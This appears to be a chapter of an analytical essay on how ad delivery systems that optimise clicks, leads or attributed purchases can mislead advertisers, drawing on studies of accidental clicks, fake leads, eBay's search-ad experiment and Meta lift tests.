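The measurement company Comscore (2009) found that only 16% of US internet users clicked on any display ad in March 2009, down from 32% in July 2007, and that 4% of users made 67% of the clicks. Because clicks are rare, chance alone would produce some of this concentration. If everyone had been equally inclined to click, the busiest 4% would have made about 31% of the clicks. The real figure was more than twice that, so some people must have been much more inclined to click than others.

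A few people may account for most purchases too, but they don't seem to have been the heavy clickers. Comscore's *New Study Shows that Heavy Clickers Distort Reality of Display Advertising* (2008) found that the 2007 group skewed towards people aged 25 to 44 with household incomes under $40,000. *Study: Heavy Clickers Account For Half Of Display Click-Throughs* (2008), in the trade publication MediaPost, reported that they did not spend heavily offline. This evidence is old and comes from computers, not phones, and Comscore was promoting other ways to measure ads. But a system that maximises clicks will tend to target such people wherever they exist, because each of them supplies many clicks.

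### Accidental clicks

Other clicks are mistakes. Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, studied how long people who clicked on ads in Yahoo's mobile apps stayed on the advertiser's page. For most ads the times fell into three clusters, which the researchers interpret as accidental clicks (centred on about 2.1 seconds), short visits by people who didn't like what they found, and longer visits. In a sample of 40 ads, the typical visit lasted about 308 seconds when the click led to a conversion and 26 seconds when it didn't.

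Yahoo kept the share of accidental clicks confidential, but the paper's proposed discounts for advertisers imply a minimum for one app. In one month of data, the proportion of valid clicks in that app was 64% of the proportion in the best app. Even if every click in the best app was deliberate, 36% of the clicks in the other app were accidental by this measure.

Other estimates are lower. MediaPost's *Facebook Will Stop Charging Advertisers In FAN For Accidental Clicks* cites the measurement firm Pixalate, which estimated that nearly 6% of clicks in smartphone apps and over 7% in tablet apps were likely accidental in July 2017. *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (Kaplan and Shtoff, 2023) found that 4.2% of clicks on Yahoo's successor network led to visits of under three seconds. That is probably an undercount, because the network could time only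 13% of clicks and the researchers treated all the others as deliberate. About a third of the timed clicks led to visits that short.

Kaplan and Shtoff also looked at what makes accidental clicks more likely. The accidental click rate was 6.4% for people who had seen ten or fewer of the network's ads in the past month, and 1.6% for those who had seen more than a thousand. People who knew the sites less well apparently made more mistakes. The ad itself made very little difference. Of two campaigns in the same position on the same site, one had a 45.5% higher click rate overall but only a 6.1% higher rate of very short clicks. So an ad that interests almost nobody still gets accidental clicks at a similar rate, and they make up a larger part of its total.

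These accidental clicks also distort the prediction model, which counts each one as a sign that the person liked the ad. Yahoo had tried deleting them from the training data, but the model then predicted too few clicks. Advertisers were still paying for the accidental ones, so the system undervalued its ads and lost auctions it should have won. Kaplan and Shtoff instead spread the accidental clicks across all the impressions where an accident could have happened. The model then predicted the right number of clicks without counting accidents as evidence of interest, and the network's revenue rose by 1.18%.

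### Cheap clicks in poor placements

Because accidental clicks depend so much on where an ad appears, some websites and apps can supply clicks very cheaply. Pechmann, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Facebook Recruitment Using Zip Codes to Improve Diversity in Health Research*, advertised for smokers to join a study on quitting. Clicks cost them $0.11 on Audience Network, which places Facebook's ads in other companies' apps, and $0.69 on Facebook itself. Yet each enquiry from a potential participant cost more through Audience Network, so its clicks must have been less than a sixth as likely to lead to one. The comparison was between periods about a year apart, and the researchers did not assign people at random, so something else may explain part of the difference.

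A sexual health clinic in Rhode Island saw a much larger gap. According to *Identifying Effective Components of a Social Marketing Campaign to Improve Engagement*, the clinic's cheapest clicks came from the dating app Grindr, at $0.36 each. But a conversion cost $48.19 through Google Search and more than $3,100 through Grindr, Facebook or Google's display ads. The true gap is uncertain, since the reported totals imply no more than six conversions outside Search. People searching for a clinic are also more likely to visit one with or without an ad, so the comparison is better evidence that click prices predict conversions badly than of which ads worked.

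Many owners of apps and websites earn money for each click, which gives them a reason to create such placements. Jakubowski (2016) acknowledged in *Quality Outcomes with Audience Network*, a post on Facebook's developer blog, that advertisers commonly paid the same for an accidental click as for one that led to a purchase. In both cases, he wrote, publishers were "delivering exactly what they are asked for".

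The following year Facebook stopped counting Audience Network clicks that led to visits of under two seconds, after finding that these were almost always accidental (Facebook's *Updates to Clicks and Impression Reporting* (2017)). AdExchanger's *Facebook Is Expelling Unintentional Clicks From Its Garden* reported that advertisers would no longer pay for them, and that Facebook would also bar apps from making the white space around an ad clickable. The two-second rule excludes the most obvious accidents, but a mistaken tap still counts if the person takes three seconds to leave, and so do clicks from habitual clickers who never buy anything.

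## Sign-ups and leads that never become customers

A sign-up should be a better proxy than a click, because nobody fills in a form by accident. Roofers, lawyers and software companies often use the delivery system to find leads and then do the selling themselves. They need lead quality, meaning leads that are real, suitable and likely to buy, but the system counts every lead the same. The language company lost £4,000 this way even though all its sign-ups were genuine.

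### How junk leads can take over a budget

Suppose a roofing company runs a Performance Max campaign to find homeowners who want a quote. When someone clicks on the ad and submits the quote form, the thank-you page reports a conversion to Google, which credits it to the ad. The model then raises its estimate of how likely similar people in similar places, such as users of the same phone app, are to submit the form. The system therefore bids more to show them the ad, wins more impressions and collects more forms from the same source.

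This loop is useful when the forms are good. *Can social media encourage diabetes self-screenings?* reports a trial in which researchers advertised a screening questionnaire to Indonesian Facebook users and had Meta count completed questionnaires. After the learning phase, daily completions tended to rise, which the researchers attribute to the algorithm finding people who resembled earlier completers.

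The model gets the same signal whether a homeowner, a roofer looking for work or a bot submits the form. In the invented example below, the company spends £1,000 a week. Forms from homeowners cost £50 each through search ads, while forms from job-seekers and bots cost £5 each through a group of phone apps.

| Week | Spent on search | Spent on apps | Homeowners' forms | Junk forms | Reported cost per lead | Cost per homeowner |
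| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £950 | £50 | 19 | 10 | £34 | £53 |
| 2 | £700 | £300 | 14 | 60 | £14 | £71 |
| 3 | £200 | £800 | 4 | 160 | £6 | £250 |

By the third week, the reported cost per lead has fallen by 82%, but the company is paying almost five times as much for each homeowner. The cost of a genuine lead is the reported cost per lead divided by the share of leads that are genuine, so a lower reported cost helps only if that share falls by a smaller percentage.

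The people who supply cheap leads eventually run out, because a town has only so many job-seeking roofers, but a script can submit the form again and again. The company may also make the problem worse, since a manager who sees leads at £6 each has an obvious reason to raise the budget.

Companies rarely publish what happened to each lead, but medical and social researchers who recruit through the same ad systems often do, because they have to check who enrolled. Their results are also easier to interpret than sales figures, since hardly anyone would have found the study without an ad or a post.

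### Real people who don't finish

The best comparison is in *How to improve representativeness and cost-effectiveness in samples recruited through meta* (Neundorf and Öztürk, 2023). In early 2021, Neundorf and Öztürk advertised a 26-question political survey on Meta in four countries, using the same picture and text in every campaign. Within each country, they spent equal amounts on campaigns set to maximise clicks and campaigns set to maximise completed surveys.

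| Country | Event Meta maximised | People who clicked | Completed surveys | Cost per completed survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Clicks | 1,598 | 756 | £0.44 |
| UK | Completed surveys | 1,597 | 1,032 | £0.33 |
| Turkey | Clicks | 17,906 | 203 | £1.76 |
| Turkey | Completed surveys | 4,603 | 1,678 | £0.21 |
| Spain | Clicks | 15,020 | 92 | £16.15 |
| Spain | Completed surveys | 4,182 | 1,709 | £0.87 |
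| Czech Republic | Clicks | 12,068 | 193 | £7.51 |
| Czech Republic | Completed surveys | 3,949 | 1,632 | £0.89 |

In Spain, 41% of the people who clicked in the completion campaigns finished the survey, compared with 0.6% in the click campaigns. The researchers offered no reward, so there was little reason to fake a response. The click campaigns seem mostly to have reached real people who like to click on things, so this is a fairly clear example of an optimiser shifting towards weak prospects.

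Respondents who finished after a click campaign were also sometimes less careful. In Turkey, 52% of them passed a check that they were reading the questions, compared with 79% in the completion campaigns. The gap was 16 percentage points in the Czech Republic and negligible in the UK and Spain.

The cost was 33% higher in the UK, close to the 31% that Wernerfelt and colleagues measured for incremental customers, but more than 18 times as high in Spain. Neundorf and Öztürk believe that as the experiment moved from one country to the next, starting with the UK, Meta's system got better at distinguishing people who would only click from those who would finish the survey. That is plausible, but they ran the experiment only once in each country, so differences between the countries could also explain the gap. I wouldn't apply either figure to another campaign, because the extra cost varied so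 much with the same ad and nearly the same questions.

*Health Research Using Facebook to Identify and Recruit Pregnant Women* (Lee, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) describes a smaller study that sought pregnant women who used e-cigarettes but not tobacco. The researchers first told Facebook to count people who reached the final page and left contact details, and later switched to counting people at the eligibility questionnaire, one step earlier. For about $300, the number of people screened rose from 82 to 172, but enrolments rose only from zero to one. Earlier ads had enrolled one woman for every $150 to $200.

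This is weak evidence against counting the questionnaire, because enrolment had dried up before the switch, and the researchers suspect that they had run out of suitable women. The next ads, which aimed at link clicks, did enrol about five women for less than $30. However, Facebook showed these ads to an audience it had built from data on the earlier enrollees, so the clicks came from an unusually well-chosen group.

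Plenty of leads also disappear without fraud or a badly chosen event. Aily, Copson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Recruitment Yield From Social Media Advertisements and Associated Costs*, spent $1,662 on Facebook ads for a trial of remote physiotherapy for knee arthritis:

| Stage | Number | Ad cost for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks | 9,879 | $0.17 |
| Completed screening forms | 423 | $3.93 |
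| People who passed the screening | 336 | $4.95 |
| People the team reached | 132 | $12.59 |
| Eligible people | 70 | $23.74 |
| People who consented | 32 | $51.94 |

A company that counted forms would have recorded a cost of $3.93 per lead. More than half of the people who passed the screening went no further because the team could not reach them. Yet Aily and colleagues were pleased with the result, since other studies had paid hundreds of dollars per participant for newspaper or radio ads. They also cite a newspaper campaign that brought in 320 phone calls but only 15 suitable volunteers. Most leads from ordinary advertising never convert either, so a low conversion rate doesn't show that an optimiser is missing the advertiser's goal. Showing that requires comparing two ways of running the same ad, as Neundorf and Öztürk did.

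### Fake sign-ups

Fraudulent sign-ups can be much more common when a study pays its participants. Pekarsky, Skiffington and colleagues offered pregnant women in Calgary CAD 10 per survey (*Social Media Recruitment Strategies to Recruit Pregnant Women*, 2022). The researchers judged 1,220 of 1,572 consent forms (78%) to be fraudulent because they had made-up names or came from IP addresses outside the area. They also rejected 237 of the 561 first surveys.

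One of their campaigns drew so many fake responses that they stopped it after a day. After they removed the fakes they could identify, it still had the lowest cost per participant of all their Facebook and Instagram campaigns, at CAD 1.44 compared with an average of CAD 7.89. Some fakes may have got through the checks, or the campaign may have got credit for people who came later, since the researchers assigned participants to campaigns by date. Either way, anyone choosing campaigns by cost per participant would have picked this one.

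Nesoff, Palamar and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Continued Usefulness of Social Media Recruitment for Surveys*, offered $20 gift cards to New Yorkers who used opioids. Their first Meta ad mentioned the payment and drew more than 1,000 automated responses within an hour. They ended up with 2,560 completed surveys, of which they rejected 93%. In 1,095 of them, the respondent claimed to have taken a drug that the researchers had invented. The team had spent $1,688 on ads, which works out at 66 cents per completed survey but $9.76 per survey they believed. (Some responses came from free posts, so neither figure is a pure advertising cost.)

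In *Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research* (Mozaffarian, Norris and Kenney, 2025), 89% of 3,561 responses to a screening questionnaire were fraudulent. Fraud checks reduced the number of respondents counted as eligible from 569 to 228.

The delivery systems probably didn't cause most of this fraud. Pekarsky and colleagues had their worst problems during a pilot that used unpaid posts, and Mozaffarian and colleagues relied mainly on posts and flyers. The burst of fakes that hit Nesoff and colleagues came too early for the system to have learned much, and they had asked Meta for clicks, not completed surveys. The common factor was the offer of payment. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* describes a long COVID survey in which fraud fell substantially after the researchers stopped mentioning payment. They stopped recruiting widely on social media at the same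 time, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

Rewards don't always attract fraud on this scale, though. Mamey, Schrager and colleagues ran ads in 2018 and 2019 that promised teenagers up to $195, and they discarded only 6% of the surveys from people who had passed the eligibility screening (*Nominal Versus Realized Costs of Recruiting and Retaining a National Sample*, 2023). An Australian study that offered a AUD 30 voucher in late 2024 found 16% of responses suspect, according to *Let's Talk aBOT Scam Online Survey Completions in Health Behavior Research*.

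Roofing companies don't pay people to request quotes, so I expect them to get fewer fake forms than paid surveys do. But there are other motives for faking them. For example, the owner of a website that earns money from ad clicks benefits if its visitors appear to convert. If the company has the delivery system count forms as conversions, each fake that the platform doesn't filter out becomes a training example, so fraud and drift can reinforce each other. These studies show that fake forms can be plentiful, but none of them measured whether this reinforcement happens.

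### Complaints about Performance Max

The evidence on leads comes mostly from people who manage ads for a living. In October 2022, less than a year after Performance Max launched, the marketer Tiffany Shears wrote on Twitter that her clients were getting a lot of fake leads from it. Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, replied that the company was "actively working to address concerns about invalid leads", Search Engine Roundtable reported. She suggested using reCAPTCHA (Google's test for telling people from bots), sending a confirmation email and reporting back which leads became customers. Another marketer, Peter Bowen, pointed out that a form check comes after the advertiser has paid for the click, which can cost over $100 in the legal business.

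Later accounts describe much the same thing. Sam Frost, a consultant, found that about 90% of one New Zealand company's Performance Max leads were fake, although Google's reports showed plenty of conversions. Some of the contact details belonged to real people who didn't remember filling in the form, which suggests fraud. *PMax*, from a Google Ads specialist's newsletter called Full Stack PPC Dispatch, describes roofing campaigns that attracted job-seekers instead of homeowners, which sounds more like the targeting drifting towards the wrong people. In Search Engine Land's *How to reduce low-quality leads from Performance Max campaigns*, Laura Schiele of the agency Jordan Digital Marketing writes that new clients are often pleased with their low cost per lead until they notice how little revenue the leads bring in.

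I think these accounts are good evidence that the problem exists but poor evidence of how common it is. All three writers sell services or manage ads for a living, and Frost ends his post by suggesting that readers hire him. Only Frost gives a number, and it concerns one client. People also tend not to write blog posts about campaigns that brought in good leads. Marketing for fraud filters is even weaker evidence. ClickCease, which sells one, gives a "real-life example" of an education company with falling lead costs and useless leads, but doesn't name it.

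The most detailed case is Workshop Digital's *How Performance Max Cut CPL by 73% While Doubling MQLs*, about a financial technology company that sells payroll cards. For one week in November 2025, the agency let Performance Max optimise for form submissions and phone calls, and 8 of the 9 leads were spam. The agency then switched the campaign to count only new customers and leads that met the client's criteria, and reports no spam in the two periods it checked afterwards.

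That is what we would expect from the feedback loop, but nine leads are very few, and the agency doesn't say how many there were after the switch. The 73% in the title compares the cost per qualified lead in Performance Max with that in the client's ordinary search ads, which were already declining. It doesn't compare costs before and after the switch.

Google's *Performance Max best practices for lead generation* warns that "AI is only as good as the inputs it receives" and recommends reCAPTCHA and qualifying questions to reduce spam. Just before that, it advises companies to simplify their forms "to maximize conversions". Both pieces of advice can be sensible, since each extra question puts off some good customers as well as bad ones. But in a report that counts submitted forms, simplifying the form immediately looks like an improvement, while adding a qualifying question looks like a loss.

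Google has also added a breakdown of results by channel, which should make a suspiciously cheap source of leads easier to spot. PPC Land reports that Google's Gemini model can now classify phone calls by whether they produced a conversion and rule out misdials. Advertisers had previously relied on call length, a rather crude proxy.

### Did the advertiser just pick the wrong event?

The platforms can argue that the system optimised for the event the advertiser chose, and that the advertiser should have chosen a better one. The survey experiment strongly supports this argument. In Spain, changing which event the system counted cut the cost of a completed survey by 95%, with no change to the ad or the budget.

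Google recommends a set of goals for getting "the highest quality leads". The set includes "Submit Lead Form" and "Sign-up" as well as later events such as "Qualified Lead", and Google tells advertisers to use the later ones where possible. Some advertisers with junk leads had picked their event from this list. Choosing any goal on it also turns on extra protections against invalid traffic, but the guidance doesn't include a figure for how much they catch.

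Small advertisers may have too few sales, or events close to a sale, to optimise for them. Google suggests bidding for the event closest to a sale that has happened at least 15 times in the past 30 days. The arthritis trial never had more than 12 consents in a month and averaged only 14 eligible people a month, so under Google's suggestion it would usually have had to bid for people the team managed to reach. Fewer than a quarter of those people went on to enrol.

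Optimising for a later event also doesn't help if that event is just as easy to fake. Completed surveys worked very well as the counted event for Neundorf and Öztürk, who paid respondents nothing. Nesoff and colleagues paid $20, and 93% of their completed surveys were worthless, even though they used reCAPTCHA and asked respondents to count the objects in a picture. If they had asked Meta to maximise completions, most of the examples it learned from could have been fake. Such tests do little against human cheats. *Methodological Insights on Recruitment and Retention From a Remote Randomized Controlled Trial* reports 297 cases of manual fraud, in which people signed up repeatedly with false details, in a trial of an app for cutting down on alcohol.

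Even genuine survey responses can come from an unrepresentative group of people. Neundorf and Öztürk wanted respondents who resembled the general population. When they let Meta choose freely who saw their ads, male graduates over 54 made up around 30% of the completed surveys in the UK, Turkey and Spain, but only 2% to 5% of the population there. Running separate ads for each combination of age, sex and education largely fixed this, but in the UK it raised the cost per survey from £0.25 to £0.47.

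I think the platforms are right that optimising for a better event can help a lot, but often wrong if they mean that the advertiser could easily have chosen one. Advertisers usually get a better event by uploading sales outcomes, which requires records and sales volume that many small companies lack.

According to TechWyse's *Google's Pay-Per-Lead Performance Max Is Not the B2B Fix*, Google planned to start moving US home and storefront services from its older Local Services Ads to a special kind of Performance Max campaign in August 2026. These businesses will keep paying only for valid leads. Their ads will appear only on Search and Maps, not on the display network or YouTube, which Schiele calls potentially "huge spam drivers". Companies with standard Performance Max campaigns get neither the pay-per-lead pricing nor the restricted placement.

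Paying per lead gives Google a reason to filter out fake leads, but Google also decides which leads are valid. It had already replaced manual disputes in Local Services Ads with automatic credits, and Search Engine Roundtable quoted a critic who described a personal injury lawyer having to pay for a call from another city about corporate law. Marvin replied that Google now credits more leads overall than under the old system. That may well be true, but it would not help the lawyer. By default, the new campaigns still aim for as many leads as the budget allows, according to Google's *Best practices for pay-per-lead goals for Performance Max campaigns*, so a real caller who will never hire anyone can still count as a success.

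## Purchases that would have happened anyway

Purchases avoid several of the problems with clicks and leads, because hardly anyone buys running shoes by accident and bots rarely pay for things. But the system counts a purchase as a success even if the customer would have bought anyway, which rewards it for showing ads to people who are already about to buy.

### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

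Let $p_1$ be a person's chance of buying if they see the ad, and $p_0$ their chance if they don't. The effect of the ad on that person is

$$\tau = p_1 - p_0$$

The delivery system's estimated action rate predicts $p_1$, but the advertiser gains only from $\tau$. If the advertiser keeps $m$ from a sale and showing the ad costs $c$, the ad is worth buying when $\tau m > c$. Lewis and Wong, who worked at Netflix, derive essentially this rule in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution* (2018) and point out that the baseline chance of buying doesn't appear in it. They complain that standard ad-buying tools "optimize for the 'wrong' metric".

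Suppose the invented shop from the opening example, which keeps $60 from each sale, can show an ad to either 10,000 loyal customers or 10,000 new prospects. Either campaign costs $4,000.

| | Loyal customers | New prospects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of buying without the ad | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of buying with the ad | 10.5% | 2% |
| Purchases after seeing the ad | 1,050 | 200 |
| Purchases the ad caused | 50 | 100 |
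| Cost per purchase | $3.81 | $20 |
| Cost per incremental purchase | $80 | $40 |
| Profit from the ads | a loss of $1,000 | $2,000 |

A system that gets credit for every purchase after an ad would target the loyal customers, because their purchases look five times cheaper. If it bid the same amount per purchase for both groups, it would offer 5.25 times as much to reach a loyal customer as a prospect, even though the ad has half as much effect on the loyal customer.

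Likely buyers aren't always hard to persuade, though. If the ad doubled everyone's chance of buying, it would cause 1,000 extra purchases among the loyal customers and 100 among the prospects, and the system would be right to prefer the loyal customers. It would still report twice as many purchases as the ad had caused, but one lift test would be enough to correct that. The system chooses the wrong people when the ad's proportional effect is so much smaller on likely buyers that showing it to less likely buyers would produce more extra purchases for the same money.

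Crediting an ad only with purchases that follow a click would exclude purchases by loyal customers who never noticed the ad, but would still count those by customers who used it as a shortcut to a shop they were going to visit anyway.

### eBay turns off its search ads

eBay found many customers of the second kind when it stopped advertising on search engines in 2012. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe the experiments, which they ran while working for the company. (Blake and colleagues published the final version in *Econometrica* in 2015.)

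The researchers started with searches that included eBay's own name, such as "ebay shoes". eBay had been paying for an ad that appeared next to a free link to the same website. In March 2012 it stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept them on Google, which provided a comparison. About 99.5% of the clicks still arrived, mostly through the free link. A later test in half of Germany's 16 states found no measurable effect on sales either, though with so few states it could easily have missed a small one.

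The larger experiment covered searches for products, such as "used gibson les paul". eBay was bidding on more than 100 million such words and phrases. For 60 days it turned off the ads in 68 of the 210 US media markets and kept them on elsewhere. In those 68 markets, attributed sales (purchases within 24 hours of a click on a Google ad) fell by over 72%. They didn't fall to zero because the researchers and Google sometimes placed a customer in the wrong market. Blake and colleagues estimate that the ads added only 0.66% to total sales, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

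Clicks were misleading here even when the ads had caused them. Most of the paid clicks that eBay lost did not come back through free search links, so the ads had been producing extra clicks, but not many extra sales.

eBay's ads did increase purchases by new customers and by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. Among people who had bought three times or more, Blake and colleagues found no significant effect. Yet eBay spent most of its ad money on frequent buyers, because they kept clicking on the ads. Even people who bought more than 50 times a year made about 4% of their purchases after clicking on a paid search ad. As in the invented example, the people most likely to buy were the least persuadable.

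The researchers then compared three ways of calculating eBay's return on this advertising:

| Method | Estimated return on investment |
| --- | --- |
| Relating sales to ad spending | 4,173% |
| The same, adjusted for region and date | 1,632% |
| The experiment | −63% |

A return of −63% means a dollar of advertising brought in about 37 cents of revenue. The 95% confidence interval runs from −124% to −3%, so the ads probably lost money, but the size of the loss is uncertain. The return also depends on public estimates of eBay's revenue and ad spending, since the real figures were confidential. If eBay actually spent about $19 million a year, instead of the estimated $51 million, the ads would have broken even under Blake and colleagues' revenue estimate. The gap between the three methods is more reliable, because they all use the same estimates.

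eBay is an unusual advertiser. Nearly everyone in the US had heard of it, and a new shop without a prominent free link could lose far more by turning off its ads. The experiments also measured only short-term sales. And the bias came mainly from the habits of people searching for things to buy, since eBay ran its own bidding software and Google was not choosing an audience for it. But a delivery system that learned from the same attributed sales would have had every reason to bid more for eBay's frequent buyers.

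Performance Max could have this problem with brand-name searches. Unless the advertiser blocks its own name, the system can show ads to people searching for it, many of whom will buy anyway. No independent experiment seems to have measured how much of Performance Max's spending goes on such searches, or how many of the resulting purchases the ads caused. eBay's results are a good reason to test this, but they don't settle the question, partly because they predate Performance Max by nearly a decade. Blocking the name could be a mistake for a company whose rivals advertise on it. Blake and colleagues saw no rivals take advantage when eBay stopped advertising on its own name, but most companies have closer competitors than eBay did.

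### Uber's app installs

Uber's story is more dramatic than eBay's, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Kevin Frisch, who ran performance marketing there in 2017, later said on a podcast that the company turned off $100 million of a $150 million annual ad budget and "basically saw no change in our number of rider app installs". *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem* (Birmingham) and *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless* (indi.ca) both quote the interview. Frisch said that many installs Uber had credited to ads reappeared as unpaid installs.

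Both accounts rely on Frisch's recollection, and neither describes a control group. Installs could have held steady because demand for Uber was growing for other reasons, which offset the installs lost to the cuts. The figures also vary; indi.ca puts the eventual cut at $120 million.

Fraud also seems to have caused much of the trouble. According to The Hustle's *Uber was swindled out of $100m in ad spend*, some ad networks reported more clicks in a day than they had active users, and others spied on what people were doing in app stores and claimed credit for installs that were about to happen. Tech.co's *How Uber's Ad Fraud Lawsuit Highlights a Billion-Dollar Brand Problem* reports that Uber sued the agency Fetch in 2017 and later dropped the case, and that Fetch countersued over unpaid invoices.

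The Uber case therefore shows how easily someone can claim credit under an attribution rule, but it is a poor example of a delivery system drifting towards likely customers on its own. A network that can detect an install before it happens doesn't need to persuade anybody, and its results will look better than those of a network that persuades people to install.

### Who sees ads on Facebook

People mostly open Facebook to look at posts, so an ad there is less likely to reach someone already on the way to a particular shop. The delivery system can still pick out people who are likely to go there soon. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016), a study of 12 lift tests on Facebook, says that the targeting engine "stacks the deck" in this way. It also points out that people who see an ad would differ from those who don't even if the system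 didn't favour likely buyers. This is partly because an ad tends to reach people its competitors are not bidding for. People also have to be online to see the ad, and those who spend more time online tend to buy more online.

One of the tests shows how large the difference can be. A retailer ran a two-week campaign in 2015 with 25.5 million people, of whom 70% could see the ads and 30% could not. Only a quarter of the first group actually saw one. (The researchers multiplied all the purchase rates by a secret constant to protect the retailer, which doesn't affect the comparisons.)

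| Group | Purchase rate |
| --- | --- |
| People who saw the ad | 0.104% |
| The same people, if they had not seen it | 0.059% |
| People who could have seen the ad but didn't | 0.020% |

The middle row is calculated from the control group, whose overall purchase rate was 0.030%. Because Facebook assigned people at random, about three quarters of the control group would not have seen the ad anyway, and those people should have bought at a rate of 0.020%. The other quarter must have bought at about 0.06% to bring the overall rate to 0.030%.

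Even without the ad, the people who saw it would have bought at about three times the rate of those who didn't see it. The ad had a large effect, raising their purchase rate by 77%, but 57% of their purchases would have happened anyway. An advertiser without a control group might have compared these two groups and concluded that the ad had raised purchases by 416%.

Statistical adjustments partly solved the problem. Comparing people of the same age and gender lowered the estimate to 221%. Adding census data and a measure based on thousands of facts about people's behaviour lowered it to 102%, and chance could explain the remaining difference from 77%.

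The adjustments did worse in a much larger study. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 Facebook experiments using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's own estimated action rates. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which ads raised conversions among people who saw them.

| Type of event | Experiment | Better statistical method | Other statistical method |
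| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For late events, the better method gave a median estimate almost five times too high. Gordon and colleagues attribute this more to the data than to the methods. To correct for the system's choices, they would have needed the information it used at each auction, which platforms don't usually keep. An advertiser has far less information than the researchers did, so it is unlikely to do better.

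A lift of 5% also means that only about one in 21 of these late conversions was incremental. The share was similar among the loyal customers in the invented example, where the ad caused 50 of 1,050 purchases.

### How accurate last-click attribution is

Many advertisers rely on last-click attribution, which credits a conversion to the most recent ad if the person clicked on it within a set period, often seven days. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, a paper mainly about a method for predicting the results of experiments, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) used 998 Meta experiments from late 2019 and early 2020 to check how well this works. Most experiments measured several events, such as page views and purchases, which gave 2,226 results.

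For each result, they compared last-click conversions per dollar with incremental conversions per dollar. The overall accuracy was an R-squared of 0.19, where

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_r \omega_r (y_r - \hat{y}_r)^2}{\sum_r \omega_r (y_r - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_r$ is the experimental result, $\hat{y}_r$ is the last-click figure, $\bar{y}$ is the average experimental result, and $\omega_r$ gives more weight to expensive campaigns. A perfect measure would score 1 and guessing the average for every campaign would score 0, so last-click attribution was only slightly better than guessing the average.

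Last-click attribution was much better at ranking campaigns than at estimating how many purchases they caused per dollar. The rank correlation between the two measures, which would be 1 if they put all the campaigns in the same order, was 0.89. A measure can rank campaigns perfectly and still have a negative R-squared. For example, if three campaigns cause 1, 2 and 3 purchases per $100 and last-click attribution reports 2, 4 and 6, the order is correct, but the squared errors add up to 14. Guessing the average of 2 for every campaign gives squared errors that add up to only 2, so with equal weights the R-squared is 1 − 14/2 = −6.

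In the real data, last-click attribution overstated incremental conversions by 33% on average. The figure was about 20% in e-commerce, 50% in retail and 100% in travel, where roughly half of the counted conversions would have happened without the ad. The R-squared was 0.90 in e-commerce but below zero in retail and travel, meaning that guessing the average would have been more accurate in those two sectors.

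Suppose a manager calls a campaign a success if it produces more incremental conversions per dollar than the median for its industry and type of event. For late events such as purchases, a manager using last-click attribution would reach a different verdict than one using the experiment about 19% of the time, usually by calling a failed campaign a success. Last-click attribution is a decent guide to which of two similar campaigns did better, but a risky way to decide whether either was worth the money.

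An overstatement of 33% is consistent with the finding that only about one in 21 late conversions was incremental, because last-click attribution ignores people who saw the ad without clicking, and they make most of the purchases that would have happened anyway. If only 70 of the 1,050 loyal customers' purchases had followed a click, last-click attribution would have credited the ad with 70 purchases, when it caused 50. A rule that also credits purchases after a view without a click, as ChatGPT's can when advertisers pay by the impression, may count many more purchases that the ad did not cause.

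Gordon and colleagues warn that last-click attribution may be much less accurate for search ads. Someone who searches for a product may already intend to buy it, whereas someone who stops scrolling to click on an ad has probably noticed something new. eBay's results support this. The Meta experiments also come from large campaigns whose advertisers chose to test them, and they predate Apple's restrictions on tracking. They compare whole campaigns, so they can't show whether a delivery system guided by last-click purchases would reach the right people within a campaign.

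### Ads that do cause sales

Steven Tadelis, one of the eBay researchers, later worked on a Meta experiment with much better results for advertisers. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment, which withheld ads from a small random share of Facebook and Instagram users. It covered more than 700,000 US campaigns by over 200,000 advertisers, all of which had asked Meta to maximise purchases. The ads increased the number of purchases by 25% and brought in $3.31 of revenue for each dollar spent.

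At that rate, an advertiser makes money if it keeps more than about 30 cents of each dollar of sales before paying for ads. An increase of 25% also means that four in five purchases by people who could see the ads would have happened anyway. The ads can still be profitable because, as Lewis and Wong's rule implies, the profit depends on how many purchases the ads add and what the ads cost, regardless of how many customers would have bought without them.

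Four of the seven authors worked for Meta and owned its stock, and Meta paid for parts of the others' work through a consulting contract. That is a reason for some caution, but random assignment makes the main result hard to dismiss, and the 663 earlier experiments also support it. Of their 1,673 results, 1,160 were positive and statistically significant, and only 10 were significantly negative.

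Returns varied widely around these averages. Advertisers with more experience, measured by past spending, number of earlier campaigns or time on the platform, earned between 22% and 122% more revenue per dollar than those with less. A positive average also doesn't show that the system chose the best people to show ads to. Meta's software could spend heavily on customers who would have bought anyway and still reach enough persuadable ones to make the campaign profitable.

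Some advertisers may also underrate their ads, because attribution misses sales in physical shops and, under a seven-day rule, sales to people who take more than a week to decide. Tadelis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a large retailer, in which 93% of the extra purchases from online ads took place in its shops. If the retailer had counted only online purchases, it would have missed these sales and might have cancelled a profitable campaign.

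## Which people the ads reach, and what that does to tests

Audience skew is a difference in make-up between the people eligible to see an ad and those who see it. An advertiser that lets the delivery system choose its audience may find that most of the people who saw its ad were men, or graduates, or over 54, although it never asked for that. Skew can arise because some groups cost more to reach, since other advertisers want them too, and because the system predicts that some groups will respond more than others. The advertiser's settings, such as its budget and the event it asks the system to optimise for, affect how much those prices and predictions matter.

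### The price of reaching women

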